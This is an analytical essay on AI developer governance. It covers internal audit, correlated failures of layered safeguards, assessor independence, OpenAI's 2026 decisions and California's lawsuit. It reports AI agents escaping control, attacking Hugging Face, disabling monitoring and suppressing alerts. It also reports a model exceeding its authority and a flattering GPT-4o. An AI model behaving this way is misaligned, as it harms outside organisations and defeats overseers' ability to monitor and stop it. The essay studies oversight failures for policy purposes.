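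Developers have concentrated on auditing models, for which they already hire outside testers. But system and governance audits could find problems that no test of a model would reveal. In the Hugging Face case, system auditors might have asked, before the agents ran, whether anyone would receive an alert if the agents reached the internet. Gomez and colleagues warned seven months before the attack that outside checks mostly did not cover the internal use of unreleased models.

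A company setting up internal audit would have to choose between using its own employees and hiring an outside firm. Employees pose less of a security risk but are less independent, because their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. Auditors could read the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time.

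The company also has to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a yearly audit of models would miss about two releases out of three. Auditing everything continuously would be expensive and would slow down the safety staff and the product teams. A sensible compromise is to check committees and release rules once a year and review dangerous-capability tests with each major release.

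The EU's code of practice gives companies a reason to start internal auditing, because signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, though that person does not have to be an internal auditor.

Internal audit will achieve little if it checks only whether staff followed the procedure. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored limited outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same limit could confirm that Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 without objecting that it had followed up only the alarming answers. To raise that objection, the auditor would need the authority to judge the reasoning and enough technical knowledge to do it well. Few people have that knowledge, and many who do already work on the models. Gomez and colleagues base their case for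 internal audit on auditing standards and theory, and it will stay untested until developers try internal audit and publish what their auditors found.

### Why four layers may protect little better than one

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

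If four layers of safeguards each miss 20% of unsafe releases and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss a given unsafe release is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

But the layers may share a source of error. The auditor may read the company's test results, the board committee may read the auditor's report, and the overseer may hear from both. Suppose in one case in ten, all four rely on the same faulty test and so miss the danger. In the other nine, they make independent mistakes, as before. The table shows how many unsafe releases would get through and how much different improvements would help.

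| Arrangement | Unsafe releases that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.16% |
| Four checks that share a faulty test in one case in ten | 10.1% |
| The same, plus a fifth check that relies on the same test | 10.0% |
| The same four, but each misses only 10% when the test is sound | 10.0% |
| The same four, but one of them always runs its own separate test | 2.1% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, adding another layer or making every layer more careful prevents almost no failures, because nearly all of them come from the shared test. Letting one checker gather its own evidence removes about four fifths of them. Nobody knows how often real checks at AI developers fail together, but the flattering version of GPT-4o is one example. None of OpenAI's formal tests looked for flattery, so any number of people could have reviewed the results without finding it.

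Technical protections can fail together too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around the company's models, including isolated training environments and monitoring, so that if one fails, others can help. This works best if the layers fail independently, but a capable model may be able to defeat more than one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

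### The five parts of independence, side by side

The table compares internal assessors at AI developers with the risk judges in four other industries.

| | Bank risk officer | Trial monitoring committee | Naval Reactors director | Delegated aircraft certifier | AI developer's internal assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The bank | Usually the sponsor | Needs the president's approval | The manufacturer, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | The developer |
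| Pay | From the bank; British and EU rules tie bonuses to the risk function's own goals | A fee, with no other continuing tie to the sponsor | From the government, with no responsibility for ships' cost or schedule | From the manufacturer | From the developer, often including shares |
| Tenure | The bank can dismiss the officer | Usually lasts as long as the trial | Eight years, unless two cabinet-level secretaries agree to end it | The manufacturer can dismiss the employee | The developer can dismiss the employee |
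| Access | Internal data, though sometimes the trading desk's own figures | Interim results that the sponsor cannot see | Controls the reactor's whole life, from design to disposal | Detailed knowledge of the design | Close access to models and tests |
| Publication | Reports to the chief executive, the board or both | Gives the sponsor a recommendation; the FDA may ask for the records | Reports to two departments | Makes findings on the FAA's behalf | The developer decides, within disclosure laws |

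No arrangement is strong in every row, though the monitoring committee's access and the Navy director's tenure partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

The main strength of an AI developer's assessor is access. The role most closely resembles that of the delegated certifier in aviation before 2020, which is a worrying precedent after the 737 MAX. The AI assessor is weaker in one respect, because the certifier acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release.

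Developers could quickly close some of these gaps by paying assessors in cash and requiring the board's consent to dismiss the most senior assessor, neither of which would require new research. Stronger rules for appointing assessors would be harder to agree on, because someone outside the company would have to know whom to choose.

### The decisions of 2026

Frameworks and scorecards cannot show whether a company will choose safety when it is expensive. OpenAI faced that choice several times in 2026, and the table lists four cases.

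| When | What went wrong or raised concern | How OpenAI found out | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the attack | Paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| August and September | GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without step-by-step human guidance | Its own tests | Classified the model as Critical and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools |
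| September 20 | A model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting | Its own monitoring | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority | Its own tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

An outside event drove the first decision. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's staff had not seen the evidence before then, so they had not had to weigh it.

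The classification of Astra looks more like the result of internal judgment. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it gathered more evidence after an earlier, uncertain assessment and concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. This finding was unwelcome because it required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place during development. However, the company began releasing the model two days later, so the finding changed the terms of the release but did not stop it. Being the first to build such a capable model can also be good publicity.

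The September pause was the fastest response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a "control room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. Like the Navy's technical authority, the control room places the means of stopping work outside the team doing it.

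OpenAI had expanded this monitoring because of the July attack, so the attack contributed to the internal detection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20%, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less expensive measure.

OpenAI also ran the new monitoring system on records of the July attack. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing how that attack had unfolded. Detecting the September breach is better evidence because that breach was new to the system.

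OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence for trusting developers' internal judgment. The company found a fault in its own tests, before the model had caused any known harm, and gave up a planned launch. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Even so, the delay has several other possible explanations. By late September, members of Congress were investigating the company, and another escape would have been much more damaging than a delay. A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, because customers do not want an agent to do things they have not allowed. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had been attractive to customers and risky only to outsiders. It is also not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee asked for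 the delay, or whether executives had already decided on it. OpenAI says that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so this one may not have been.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident recommended, though the company's leaders still judge whether the proof is good enough.

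### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputes that OpenAI's judgment was sound. He sued the company on November 16, claiming it had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames an internal culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Preventing another attack requires knowing which happened, though the complaint does not have to establish it. If staff saw the signs and explained them away, the problem is motivated reasoning, and better monitoring will give them more warnings to explain away. If nobody saw the signs, better monitoring may be most of the remedy.

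OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI did take these steps, and the published reports went further than the law required. But the steps mostly concern its conduct after the attack, and the fact that other labs have the same problem does not show that OpenAI was watching its agents closely enough.

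International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of its size, though the court could count violations differently. The larger threats are orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

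OpenAI reported to the attorney general's office more than 80 incidents in which it said it had lost control of agents during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. A long list could mean that OpenAI's controls were poor, that it searched its records thoroughly, or both. A rival that had searched less thoroughly would have a shorter list and might look safer.

Using such a list in court gives every developer a reason to search less carefully or to define an incident more narrowly. Aviation's confidential reporting system reduces this problem by limiting penalties for honest mistakes. California could offer lighter penalties for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly, and keep the heaviest for those it conceals. Lighter penalties would not excuse the harm to Hugging Face, but they would make it less risky for a safety team to report what it finds.
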